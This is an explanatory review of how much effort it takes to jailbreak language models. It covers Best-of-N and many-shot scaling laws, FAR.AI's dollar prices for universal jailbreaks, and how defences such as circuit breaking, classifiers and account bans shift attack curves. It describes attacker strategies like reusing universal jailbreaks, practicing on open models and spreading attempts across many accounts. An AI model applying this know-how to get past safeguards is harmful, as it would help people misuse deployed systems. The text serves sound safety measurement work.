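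The count of 274 attempts also excludes the work of producing the examples in the opening, which came from answers the researchers had already obtained by jailbreaking Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini on other requests. Longer inputs also cost more to process, so making 22 times fewer attempts doesn't make the attack 22 times cheaper.

### One input that works on many requests

Best-of-N searches separately for each request, so doubling the number of requests roughly doubles the total number of attempts. An attacker who finds one text that works on many requests can reuse it without searching again. A full PrePAIR search uses at most 30 rounds on four requests, or 120 answers, which is less than one attempt for each of the 159 requests in the test set. An attacker may need several searches, but even ten would add fewer than eight attempts per request.

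FAR.AI's recent *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, warns that people with little skill could reuse a single text, unchanged, across many harmful requests. The developer of an open model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Such a text makes failures correlated. Suppose an attacker with a given budget has an expected ASR of 10%. If the outcomes on 159 requests are independent, about 16 requests will break, usually give or take four. But if the attacker has a 10% chance of finding a text that breaks every request, and otherwise breaks none, the expected ASR is still 10%, while the number of broken requests is either 0 or 159. A company that wants to avoid a large failure faces a very different risk in the second case.

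Correlation also weakens the evidence from a test with no successes. If a search for a universal text fails, trying the failed text on 1,000 more requests provides more evidence about that text but hardly any about whether the next search will succeed. And since others can copy a text that works, one attacker's budget matters less than the total effort of everyone searching.

### Longer inputs instead of more attempts

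Attackers can also put more effort into each input. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied inputs that open with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and end with the attacker's actual request. Hughes and colleagues later added this kind of opening to Best-of-N. The horizontal axis of the curve is n, the number of examples in a single input.

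On several tasks, the attack never worked against Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On questions about harmful personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested. On requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, success was still rising when the inputs reached nearly 70,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes.

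Anil and colleagues measured the probability P that a model would give a particular harmful answer, which let them see progress even when P was far too small to observe a success. They fit

−E[log P] = Cn^(−α) + K

where E means the average over requests and answers, and C, α and K are constants. If K is zero, this is a power law. It looks like the Best-of-N formula, but the quantities are different. Here a longer input raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while in Best-of-N each request's p stays the same and the attacker makes more attempts.

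The explanation also seems to differ. The Best-of-N power law can come from averaging over requests of different difficulty. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples in their input, and they suggest that the attack relies on the same ability, called in-context learning. Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones learned faster from the examples and so had larger exponents.

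Longer inputs can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose that for one request K is zero, α is 0.5, and P is about one in a million with four examples, so that −log P is 14. With 64 examples, n is 16 times as large, so −log P falls by a factor of four, to 3.5, and P rises to about 3%. An attacker who kept using four examples would need about 36,000 times as many attempts to have the same chance of getting that answer. A curve measured with short inputs may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can send long ones.

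The formula doesn't give an ASR directly. Averaging log P gives a lot of weight to the requests with the smallest P. If P is 0.5 for one request and one in a million for another, the ordinary average is 25%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 0.07%. P also refers to one exact answer, while a judge would accept many others, so the ASR could still reach 100% even though a positive K limits how likely that one answer can become.

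Changing the format of the examples and ordinary safety training both moved the line up or down without much effect on its slope. Examples about discrimination alone didn't help with requests about deception, but a varied mix that left out deception worked about as well as examples on deception itself. Anil and colleagues think a long and varied enough input might work as a universal jailbreak.

Combining two attacks that each work well alone doesn't always make a stronger attack. Adding one that used only ordinary text raised the chance of a harmful answer at every input length tested. Adding a specially optimized string of characters helped greatly when the input contained no examples, but much less in longer inputs.

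### Computing power

Counting attempts is unfair when one attack does far more work per attempt than another. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) instead measured the computation an attacker uses on each input, as a fraction of the computation originally used to train the model. The study tested open models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

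All three attacks in the comparison add a short string to the input. One keeps trying random strings until it succeeds or runs out of budget, much like Best-of-N. The other two, GCG and BEAST, use the results of each step to choose the next string. GCG also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

Most of the tasks were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email was spam, and an attack succeeded if it changed the model's answer from right to wrong. Only one task used harmful requests, so the results are better evidence about attacks on language models in general than about jailbreaks.

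Success rose smoothly with attack compute, both for ordinary models and for models trained to resist attacks. Howe and colleagues draw some of these curves on a scale that shows the logarithm of the odds, ASR/(1 − ASR). If such a curve is a straight line against the logarithm of compute F, with slope k, then

surviving share = 1/(1 + cF^k)

for some constant c. At large F this becomes a power law with exponent k. A straight line on this scale would therefore make the same kind of prediction about large budgets as the curves discussed earlier, with compute in place of attempts. The GCG runs on the models with extra training stopped after at most 128 steps, so the curves don't show whether this continues for much longer attacks.

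Larger models weren't always harder to attack. When the task was to judge film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. But on the spam task, the success rate was higher for a model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million. On the task with harmful requests, larger Qwen models were harder to attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

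The study also compared the attacker's compute with the defender's. The researchers repeatedly attacked a model and trained it on the successful attacks, a method called adversarial training. For the spam task, they plotted the compute needed to reach an ASR of 2% against the compute used for this training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double their compute each time the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so the attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing compute by a smaller factor than the defender. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

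The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models. Howe and colleagues think that if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more effort than defending it. But an attack success rate of 2% only shows how soon the easiest cases fail, so the comparison could come out differently for the hardest ones.

A defender can also use more compute while the model is answering. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that this can reliably make a model more robust. An attack curve for a reasoning model may therefore hold only for the amount of thinking time used in the test.

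### The price of a reliable jailbreak

For current models, the most detailed public estimates of effort are in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI reached the prices it published in July 2026. FAR.AI built candidate jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques, and counted a candidate as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

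The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The report says that expert guidance led to roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random combinations did, with only half as many tries. The share of candidates that worked rose from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5, a factor of 12, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a factor of 26. To find a universal jailbreak on Gemini, an attacker would need to test about 56 random combinations on average, but only two or three of the experts' combinations. The experts didn't tailor their combinations to any particular model, and Timm and colleagues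 think that doing so would have produced even more universal jailbreaks.

The average costs in the table are simply the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker who needs only one would have to pay. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Candidates that pass go through a longer test, and the search ends when one proves reliable. The estimated cost is

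c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × n/W × r

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance of passing the short test, and n is the number of candidates. W is the sum of the candidates' chances of passing both tests, so the attacker has to go through n/W candidates on average. The factor r, which is at least 1, raises the price if the successful candidates are near-duplicates, because an attacker who hasn't yet found the idea behind them can't find any of them.

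The figure of 103 attempts comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With that many attempts, a candidate that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 5% chance of being judged better than 75%, and one that succeeds 85% of the time has about an 80% chance.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 10% of candidates pass the short test, one in 50 passes both, and none are duplicates. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average and spends about $44. Without the short test, the same search would cost about $258. The short test is a simple way to use earlier results, yet in the published estimates, skipping it raised the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11.

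The counting method can also change which area looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyberattacks as the cheapest area on Grok 4.5, at $24. With the full formula, cyberattacks cost $206, the most of the four areas where random search succeeded, and chemical weapons are the cheapest at $102. This may be because many of the successful cyber candidates were variations on the same idea.

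### What the $14,000 figure means

FAR.AI used the rule of three to calculate its minimum price of $14,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. No candidate worked, and setting W, the number of working candidates, to zero would have made the price infinite, so Timm and colleagues set it to 3. An attacker would then have to try n/3 candidates on average, where n is the number tested, which makes the bound about a third of the cost of trying them all. The bound therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. If the researchers had tested ten times as many candidates without success, it would have been ten times higher.

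The bound also applies only to the average cost. If the true average were $14,200, an attacker who spent $1,420 would still succeed about 10% of the time. The report gives the same $14,200 bound for every model and area in which random search found nothing, including biological weapons on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so readers can't tell from it which of those cases is safest.

The 67 techniques also allow more than 100 million combinations. By the same rule, if a test of 1,000 random combinations found no universal ones, about 300,000 of the 100 million could still be universal.

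The judge may also have missed some. People checked 600 answers and found that it had missed 24% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. If those rates held for every candidate, a candidate would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured rate of 75%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted universal jailbreaks. In the checked sample, however, people found no harmful answers from the two models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the judge missed none there.

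The $14,000 price also leaves out the most capable attackers, because Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that keep changing an attack in response to the target's answers. They plan to include such methods in later versions. The price covers the charge for using the model but not the work of building the toolkit. For now, it is a minimum only for someone who searches these combinations at random.

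### Expert time

Measuring effort in hours of expert work counts everything a person does to improve an attack, such as reading refusals and thinking of new approaches. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose 42-fold in six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute still succeeded on every system it tested.

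The time also depended heavily on the subject. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single figure for a model's resistance can hide this difference, just as an average ASR hides the hard tail. Open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

These times are for universal jailbreaks, which Davies defines as those that let a user carry out a harmful process involving many interactions with the model, as opposed to getting it to say something toxic once. A jailbreak that produces one harmful answer could take much less time.

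The figures are individual times, not a curve of success against hours, so they can't show how many more jailbreaks an expert would find in 70 hours than in 7. They may also vary a lot by chance. If a single search took 7 hours, and the chance of success was the same in every hour, the 95% interval for the average search time would be about 2 to 280 hours. Experts who learn as they go won't have a constant chance of success, but one search would still be weak evidence about the average.

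Davies also found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements in safety to engineering work rather than greater intelligence. A tester therefore can't safely assume that a newer, more capable model has a flatter attack curve than its predecessor.

### Converting one measure into another

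For one fixed attack on one model, the number of attempts is easy to convert into other measures of effort. Multiplying it by the price per attempt gives the total cost, and multiplying it by the compute per attempt gives the total compute. A power law in attempts is therefore also a power law in dollars or compute, with the same exponent. Conversion becomes difficult when the attack changes, and the studies also differ in what they count as success.

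| Study | Effort | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Attempts per request, up to 10,000 | One harmful answer to that request | Close to a power law in −log(ASR) |
| Anil and colleagues | Examples in one input, up to several hundred | The probability of a particular harmful answer | Power law in −log P |
| Howe and colleagues | Compute per input | A wrong classification or a harmful answer | Smooth rise |
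| Timm and colleagues | Dollars spent on the model | One jailbreak that works on 75% of an area's requests | An average price |
| Davies | Hours of expert work | One jailbreak that supports a whole harmful process | Individual times |

The number of attempts with one attack that matches a single attempt with another depends on how many attempts the attacker has already made. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.37 for random text changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM. With those exponents, when the number of attempts is large, an attacker would need 10^(0.37/0.16), or about 200, times as many ADV-LLM attempts to match the effect of making ten times as many random changes.

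The same is true of longer inputs. In the invented example of many-shot jailbreaking, going from 4 examples to 16 helps as much as making about 1,100 times as many attempts, but going from 16 to 64 adds only another factor of 33. An attacker with a fixed amount of money would do best to add examples until spending more on them helped less than spending the same amount on repeated attempts, and then switch to repeated attempts. A curve that varies only the input length or only the number of attempts can't show how well combining the two works.

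Some kinds of effort can't replace others. An attacker with only ordinary access to a closed model can't get the internal calculations that GCG needs, however much money they spend. Anil and colleagues note that the basic form of their attack requires API access, because ordinary chat services don't let users insert made-up earlier exchanges.

Multiplying expert hours by a wage converts them into dollars, but the total is an unreliable measure of effort. An expert may spend an hour finding a method that saves thousands of attempts, or find nothing, and someone without the necessary skill can't get the same result by working longer. Once an expert has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it at almost no cost, so the first success may cost thousands of times as much as the next.

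Comparisons between models may carry over to other attack methods better than the measured amounts do. Timm and colleagues calculated the average success rates of random and expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five areas. The random and expert-guided rankings of these ten model-area pairs had a correlation of 0.93, although the experts' success rates were much higher. The order of the four models by price also stayed the same when the researchers varied the settings of their formula. A random test can therefore help show where a more skilled attacker is likely to succeed, at least when both use the same techniques. It can't show how much effort that attacker will need, and an attacker with a different technique might find a different weakness.

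## How defences and limits on attempts change the curve

A defence can slow an attacker by shifting the curve, so that reaching a given success rate takes a fixed multiple of the attempts it took before. It can instead change the slope, so that the multiple grows with the number of attempts. The two effects look alike in a small test.

Suppose that 20% of requests to an undefended model remain unbroken after 100 attempts, and that this share falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with an exponent of 0.4. One defence divides each request's chance of being broken on a single attempt by ten. Another leaves the same share unbroken after 100 attempts but halves the exponent.

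| Surviving share | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 20% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Every p divided by ten | 50% | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| Exponent halved to 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 8.0% |

After 100 attempts the two defences look equally good. The first always multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by 10, while the second multiplies it by 10 at 100 attempts, by 100 at 10,000 and by 1,000 at a million.

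A filter that blocks 99% of harmful answers to each request shifts the curve but doesn't change its exponent, because the exponent falls only if p falls by a larger factor on hard requests than on easy ones. With an exponent of 0.4, about six times as many requests still fail after many attempts as would without the filter. If the filter instead blocks every harmful answer to some requests, p is zero for those requests and the curve levels off below 100%.

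Comparing fitted exponents is a poor way to tell whether a defense has shifted the curve or changed its slope. In Biroli's proposed log-normal model, the exponent rises with N, so a pure shift lowers the exponent measured at any given number of attempts. In the earlier log-normal example, dividing every p by ten would lower the exponent at 10,000 attempts from 1.1 to 0.8. A more reliable test compares the number of attempts needed to reach the same ASR with and without the defense, at several values of the ASR. If the ratio of the two numbers stays constant, the defense has shifted the curve, whatever its shape.

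### Training against many-shot attacks

The most direct measurements of slope come from many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker adds examples to one input instead of making more attempts. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether by supervised or reinforcement learning, moved the line but did not reduce its exponent. With K = 0 in their formula, the attacker can cancel a doubling of C by using 2^(1/α) times as many examples, or four times as many if α is 0.5. Training the model to respond harmlessly to many-shot inputs also failed once the inputs were long enough. Schaeffer, a co-author, reports more success with modifying the prompt, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

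Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper response. They also tested input sanitization, where the service removes the special markers that separate a user's turns from the model's, so the attacker has to imitate them. On one set of harmful requests, the slope was −0.022 with sanitization alone and −0.011 after the extra training. On two other sets, and on a test that tried to make the model insult people, the slope after training was close to zero or slightly positive, so adding examples to the prompt no longer helped the attacker.

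The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ackerman and Panickssery used at most 48 examples, while Anil and colleagues used hundreds and based their pessimism on very long inputs. On the set where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery extend a fitted line well past their data to project that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, which is about four times as much text as the model can take. A flatter line in the number of examples also doesn't imply a flatter curve in the number of attempts, which neither study measured.

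### Circuit breaking and classifiers

There is less evidence on repeated attempts. Hughes and colleagues ran Best-of-N on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. After 10,000 attempts the ASR was 52%, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. Cygnet, a Gray Swan system that adds undisclosed defenses to circuit breaking, reached 67% after the researchers tuned its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). In an online discussion after the paper's release, they judged that circuit breaking had slightly changed the exponent as well as moving the curve.

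The comparison is unreliable because the ordinary Llama 3 8B has no stable exponent, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues left it out of their fits. The circuit-broken model also has a much lower ASR, which by itself makes the slope of −log(ASR) look flatter.

The order in which requests broke may be better evidence. If circuit breaking divided every p by the same number, the order of difficulty would stay the same. But the ranking of requests by difficulty on the circuit-broken model had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the rankings on other models, whereas 0.6 to 0.8 was typical. Circuit breaking therefore probably protects some requests much more than others. We can't tell from the correlation whether those requests are the ones in the hard tail.

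In the same discussion, the researchers expected classifiers that screen inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly, and planned to measure this next. Nobody seems to have published Best-of-N curves with and without such classifiers to test the prediction. The large classifier trials since then used human attackers and measured other things.

*Constitutional Classifiers (2025)* describes the first trial, which involved thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. Classifiers cut the success rate of attacks well below the rate with safety training alone. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking, which suggests that the classifiers can block a whole method, or at least make it too slow to be worth using.

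In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked red-teamers for one method that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
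|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the input | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheaper two-stage version of the second system | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

The second system looks twice as strong as the first, but the counts are tiny. If both had the same true rate, the second would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. An average rate also can't show whether the curve shifted or its slope changed. Telling these apart would require the share of red-teamers who had succeeded after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries on each system.

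*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component (2026)* gives success rates by number of tries, though only for prompt injection (hidden instructions) and only on a very small open model. A combined defence cut the success rate from 51% to 19% with one try, from 87% to 46% with three, and from 99.8% to 86.5% with ten. These figures nearly match 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of tries and p is the chance of success on each try, with one value of p for the undefended model and a lower one for the defended model. The defence therefore means an attacker needs about 3.5 times as many tries to reach the same success rate, which makes little difference to an attacker who has ten.

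### Published figures for deployed models

Most figures that developers publish on success by number of attempts also concern prompt injection, so they are indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The table combines figures from The Decoder (Opus 4.5), VentureBeat (Opus 4.6) and Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 4.6 row and all the Claude figures from that card were measured without additional safeguards.

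| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 |

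The newer benchmark has 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. Its method builds on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, as described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections? (2026)*.

As with Opus 4.5, success in the other rows rises more slowly than it would if p were the same everywhere. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a uniform p of 3.1% would give 38% success after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20%. However, so few points constrain the curve only loosely. For Opus 4.5, a straight line in −log(ASR) through the first two points predicts 68% at 100 attempts, while a Beta distribution through the same points predicts 86%. The measured value was 63%.

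The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is consistent with a shift, since dividing every p by three would reproduce both of Opus 5's figures. But nearly any improvement would be consistent with a shift at success rates this low, because the ASR rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts whatever the distribution of p.

Anthropic also ran longer tests, in which an automated attacker trained on the scenarios made 200 attempts on each. Across 40 coding scenarios, 17.4% of its attempts on Opus 4.8 without extended thinking succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios. When Anthropic added probes, a safeguard that checks incoming material for hidden instructions, the success rate fell to 4.1%, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 26 scenarios.

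Dividing every p by the same number can explain that result. If half of the scenarios have a p of 0.34 and the other half a p of 0.01, then on average 37 of the 40 break within 200 attempts. Dividing every p by 4.2 lowers that to 27 or 28. The probes may have had a more complex effect on the tail, but a uniform reduction is enough to explain the success rates at 1 and 200 attempts.

The tests with a computer screen had only 14 scenarios. Opus 5 with extended thinking failed in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, all in the same scenario. By the rule of three, the success rate per attempt in each of the other 13 could still be as high as 1.5%, and at that rate an attacker with 2,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The older figures for Opus 4.6 probably come from an equally small set. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered success after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%,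 which matches a drop from 11 to 8 out of 14.

Anthropic's strongest safeguards for browser use blocked every attack in 129 environments, with ten attempts at each. At 95% confidence, the success rate per attempt is therefore at most about 0.2% on average across the environments, but it could be as high as 26% in any single one.

OpenAI's figures for the same generation are averages over attempts. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate after 100 independent attempts could be anywhere from 3.77% to 98%, depending on how p varies across cases. It would be 3.77% if a few cases always break and the rest never do, and 98% if every case has the same p.

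### When the service catches failed attempts

In these tests, attackers face no penalty for failed attempts, but a company that runs a model can monitor users, limit how fast they send requests and ban them. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

A rate limit on its own only spreads the same attempts over more time. At 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days. The delay helps if the company uses it to fix weaknesses, because later attempts are then less likely to succeed.

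Bans change the calculation more. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the service catches each failed attempt with probability q and closes the account. The attacker gets to make another attempt only after a failure that goes unnoticed, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The chance of ever succeeding is therefore

p + p(1 − p)(1 − q) + p(1 − p)²(1 − q)² + … = p / (p + q − pq)

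If each attempt has a success chance of p = 0.0001 and a ban chance of q = 0.01, the attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, the attacker would have a 63% chance after 10,000 attempts and would eventually succeed. With bans, the account lasts about 100 attempts on average, so being willing to keep trying for longer doesn't help. But if p is 0.1, the attacker still succeeds 92% of the time, because success usually comes before the ban.

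Across a whole test set, a catch probability of q has much the same effect as a limit of 1/q attempts. The table uses the earlier Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4), with the attacker having one account for each request.

| Chance of catching a failed attempt | Requests ever broken | ASR with a fixed budget of 1/q |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 74% at N = 100 |
| 0.1% | 85% | 89% at N = 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 94% | 96% at N = 10,000 |

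When q is small, the share of requests that never break is proportional to q^b. With b = 0.4, detection has to become ten times as good to protect about 2.5 times as many requests.

If the attacker opens 100 accounts, each with about a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises back to 63%. Together the accounts allow about 9,900 attempts, so the chance is almost the same as with 10,000 attempts and no bans.

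What the bans add is cost. If an attempt costs c and a replacement account costs a, the expected spending before a success is roughly

[c + (1 − p)qa] / p

At one cent per attempt and $20 per account, with the same p and q as before, the expected cost of a success is about $2,100 with bans, instead of $100 without them. The cost rises by about the same factor for every request with a small p, so as long as accounts are for sale, bans shift the attacker's curve in dollars but don't change its exponent. If the attacker can get only five accounts, the chance of success cannot rise above about 5%. Identity checks and other ways of linking accounts can therefore matter more than a better detector.

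Treating q as constant is a simplification. A service that tolerates a few suspicious messages before banning the account limits attackers to something closer to a fixed number of attempts. The formula also assumes the attacker needs many attempts. AI4I (2026), which ran the tests of fixed disguises on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, found that almost all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that revise the input after a refusal. These usually succeeded within one or two revisions. With a q of 1%, the service would have caught such an attacker only 1% or 2% of the time.

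An attacker can also practice on an unmonitored model, such as an open one, and then try only the best inputs on the guarded service. This may help less when the guarded model is more robust than the practice model. In the prompt-injection competition, attacks found on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones, although attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on others.

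### From attack effort to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could base one on attack effort, measured in time. Members of a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and each produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. When a tester would have been banned, the developer lets them continue and adds the delay a ban would have caused, which a separate team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend.

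The next step converts time into risk. Let E(r) be the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, and let Q be the number of requests a person would make per day without safeguards. Then

P_with(r/Q + E(r)) = P_without(r/Q)

where P_with and P_without are a person's chances of causing the harm after a given time, with and without safeguards. Suppose a project needs 200 requests at ten a day, and evading the safeguards for all of them takes another 30 days. After 50 days the person is then as likely to succeed as they would have been after 20 days with an unguarded model, and fewer people will persist that long. The developer averages P_with over how long people are willing to persist, then multiplies by the expected number of projects per year and the damage from each success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the AI gives the risk the model adds.

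The argument relies on values of E(r) beyond the range the red team measured, where the trend may not hold. Suppose a tester needs ten hours for each of the first five requests. At that rate, 200 requests would take 2,000 hours. But if another ten hours of work produces a universal jailbreak, the total is about 60 hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this extrapolation is difficult, so they prefer a red team that keeps working for as long as the model is in use.

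It also has to carry over from a few testers to everyone with access. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on their final system without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a constant rate, the rule of three puts the upper bound at one per 570 hours. Outsiders who spend 10,000 hours on the same system could find as many as 18, and one is enough if they share it. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

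Clymer and colleagues plan for such a discovery by having the developer promise to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach the limit. In a simulation with example values, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because the people misusing it still needed time to finish their projects. That margin disappears if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, and the paper leaves such cases as an open problem.
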